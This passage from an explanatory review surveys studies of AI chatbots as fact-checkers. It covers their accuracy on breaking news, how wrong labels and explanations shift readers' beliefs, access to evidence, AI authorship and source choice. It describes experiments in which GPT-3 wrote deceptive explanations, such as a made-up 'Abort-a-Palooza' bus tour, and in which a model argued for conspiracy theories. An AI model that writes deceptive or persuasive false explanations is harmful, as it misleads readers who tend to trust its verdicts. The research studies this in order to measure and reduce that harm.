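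Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both checked. On 13.6 per cent, one chatbot rated the claim true and the other false, so at least one was wrong.

Chatbots do worse on breaking news. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers. Since February 2026, Full Fact has put claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models just before publishing its own articles about those claims. Some models called AI-generated political banners and a fake council poster genuine, and some said footage shot elsewhere came from Iran or Israel. Before Full Fact publishes, there is often no published fact-check for a model to find. He, Horne and Nevo took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which their chatbots could search,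 so their accuracy figures are probably too high for new claims.

Chatbots did better with established falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse. Results also varied by model. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) tested chatbots on questions that American voters might ask, and found that 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 66 per cent of Grok 4.3's.

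### When the verdict is wrong

In experiments by He, Horne and Nevo, the chatbots' mistakes also changed people's minds. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when a chatbot confirmed a true headline. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants already had some sense that the headline was false.

An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered readers' trust, though it ought to leave their opinion unchanged. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was unsure about false headlines, readers believed them more. Readers may take an inconclusive verdict as a hint that a claim is true or false, and which one may depend on the wording. ChatGPT often wrote that an event was possible, which could sound like mild support, while "unverifiable" sounds like a warning.

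Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, separated the effect of a wrong label from the effect of a wrong explanation. GPT-3 wrote one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements. For the headlines, the prompt included sample explanations from LIAR-PLUS, the dataset of PolitiFact verdicts. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called it true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

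The 1,192 participants each rated 20 headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 to 5. After seeing the system's feedback, they could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

For false headlines, a deceptive label raised belief by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the label accounted for about 70 per cent of the total change in belief.

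The researchers also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. They measured persuasion by how far ratings moved, which favours deceptive explanations. Someone who correctly rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards false when an honest system calls it false, but three points towards true when a deceptive system calls it true.

Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given.

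The researchers mislabelled at least one trivia item. They treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classed the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This doesn't affect the results for headlines.

Developers of fact-checking systems don't ask for deceptive explanations, but a system that chooses a wrong label first may write one anyway, as LLaDA often did in Devasier's test. Danry and colleagues selected well-written explanations and checked their facts and logic, so these were probably more persuasive than a typical mistake by GPT-3. Newer models write more fluently even without such selection.

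### Advice with bad reasons or none

In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) tested how good an explanation has to be to change minds. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right), before and after seeing advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was wrong for half the statements. Participants saw the advice alone, with an implausible explanation (such as one that mentioned cats when the statement was about humans), or with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT 3.5. The table gives averages across the ten statements.

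| Advice | Moved towards the AI's answer | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 58% | 24% |
| Label with an implausible explanation | 60% | 25% |
| Label with a plausible explanation | 69% | 35% |

"Changed sides" includes people who had no opinion before. An implausible explanation worked about as well as no explanation, even though 42 per cent of its recipients complained about the quality of the advice. Plausible explanations raised the figures in both columns by about 11 points.

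Adding an explanation to the label could change what most people in a group believed. Before the advice, the majority was right about three of the five statements the AI got wrong. The label alone reversed none of these majorities, adding an implausible explanation reversed one, and adding a plausible explanation reversed all three.

Participants in the experiment had little at stake and could not look anything up. Most also had little medical training, so they had little knowledge to check the AI's reasons against. Still, a bad explanation didn't stop them from relying on the AI, which undermines the hope that readers will ignore a system once its reasoning is visibly poor.

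Longer conversations with a model can also mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as a model instructed to debunk it lowered belief. Instructing the model to be accurate sharply reduced its ability to mislead. The study used theories that each participant was unsure about, so committed sceptics might have been harder to convince.

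### Evidence within reach

Readers might catch more errors if they could compare the verdict with its evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a label from a language model, the model's percentage certainty and two evidence documents they could click to open. The model was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's label or do more research.

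One group also received a verdict explanation, which used the evidence to justify the label. Another received an uncertainty explanation produced with the CLUE method, which described the agreements and conflicts behind the model's certainty. The third group received no explanation.

| Measure | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's label when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
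| Used the AI's label when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Readers used wrong labels about 36 per cent of the time, which is called overreliance. The explanations did not significantly change this rate. Each group made about 280 decisions on wrong labels, so even the seven-point gap between the two kinds of explanation is within the margin of error.

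Participants who saw an explanation opened less of the evidence than those without one, but were about as good at telling right labels from wrong ones. The explanations may have saved them time, since they quoted or summarised the evidence and participants could check a suspicious passage. One participant wrote that the explanations helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

Warren and colleagues discuss earlier work by Si and colleagues, which found that convincing but wrong explanations could mislead people checking claims. Contrasting information, such as reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false, helped people judge more critically. Warren and colleagues suggest that their own explanations did less harm because they pointed to specific evidence, while the earlier ones gave a general summary, but they did not compare the two styles directly.

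The uncertainty explanations confused some participants. For a false claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the model's certainty in its label was 31 per cent. The explanation listed matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", as reasons for doubt, though these phrases are irrelevant to how much energy a windmill generates.

Participants who trusted the system more used its explanations more and the evidence less. Across the whole sample, they also used the AI's label more often, but the paper reports the opposite relationship within each of the three groups. That combination is very unlikely with random groups of similar size, so one of the results is probably a reporting error.

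Participants in this experiment checked the evidence more thoroughly than people usually do. All but three of the 208 opened at least one document, while in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues describe, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links an AI system gave them. In the experiment, the documents were on the same page as the claim, and checking them was the task. On X, most of Grok's answers don't name a source.

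The researchers had also removed the names of the sources. Some participants then judged reliability by whether a passage contained statistics, which can easily appear in a false document.

### Knowing that an AI wrote it

In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 people, telling some that a human had produced a fact-check and others that AI had been involved. The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones either way, even those who had not viewed AI positively beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI had played a part.

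PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with GPT-4o made 955 people less confident in a conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief, whether or not they recognised that they were talking to an AI.

AI authorship matters more when people associate the system with a political side. Renault and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity as the author made no such difference. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks on X, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive.

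He, Horne and Nevo found a weaker effect. Most participants noticed which way a chatbot leaned, but its verdicts still changed how much they trusted headlines. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that conflicted with a participant's own views. Trust in those headlines rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Unlike Grok, these chatbots had no public reputation, and participants knew only which news outlets each one searched, so the difference between the studies may come more from Grok's name than from its answers.

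The sources a verdict cites can also help correct readers. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans political falsehoods followed by AI verdicts that cited a source from their own side, the other side or a third party. Citing a source from the reader's own side worked better when the falsehood also favoured that side. A system could use this to correct more people, but it might leave out the strongest evidence if it chose sources mainly for their appeal.

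### Why the experiments disagree

The accuracy of the AI explains part of the difference between the disappointing result with ChatGPT 3.5 and the better results with newer chatbots. The trust changes that He, Horne and Nevo measured allow a rough calculation. Trust discernment is the difference in average trust between true and false headlines, so its gain is:

G = (average change for true headlines) − (average change for false headlines)

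If a chatbot is right about 90 per cent of each kind of headline and wrong about the rest, the reactions in the first study give:

G = (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96) − (−0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 1.40

With ChatGPT 3.5's record on the 40 headlines, counting "unsure" as "unverifiable", the same reactions would raise discernment by only 0.29. The corresponding gains in the second study are 1.62 and 0.91. If every verdict were either right or wrong, the reactions in the first study would lower discernment once the chatbot was right less than about 45 per cent of the time.

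These figures are rough, because participants might trust a less accurate chatbot less and because the reactions to wrong verdicts come from the relatively few headlines the chatbots got wrong. Still, the calculation predicts some benefit from ChatGPT 3.5, and DeVerna and colleagues found none, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The tasks also differed. DeVerna and colleagues compared separate groups, whose members answered yes or no once per headline. He, Horne and Nevo had people question a chatbot that cited sources and then adjust a rating they had just given, which makes a change easier to detect. Asking a question may also make people pay more attention than seeing a verdict they didn't request.

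The experiments on wrong verdicts deliberately made about half of the advice wrong, a much higher share than He, Horne and Nevo's chatbots produced. The experiments by Sergeeva and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues therefore show how far a mistake can move a reader, but not how much harm a chatbot does overall. Warren and colleagues found that participants resisted wrong verdicts more, probably because they could open the evidence and could ask for more research instead of choosing between true and false.

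Real readers also choose what to check and which source to ask. In the second study by He, Horne and Nevo, 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Correct verdicts still changed trust by about as much as when the researchers assigned the chatbots. But the right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate in both studies, so the people who chose it received more wrong verdicts.
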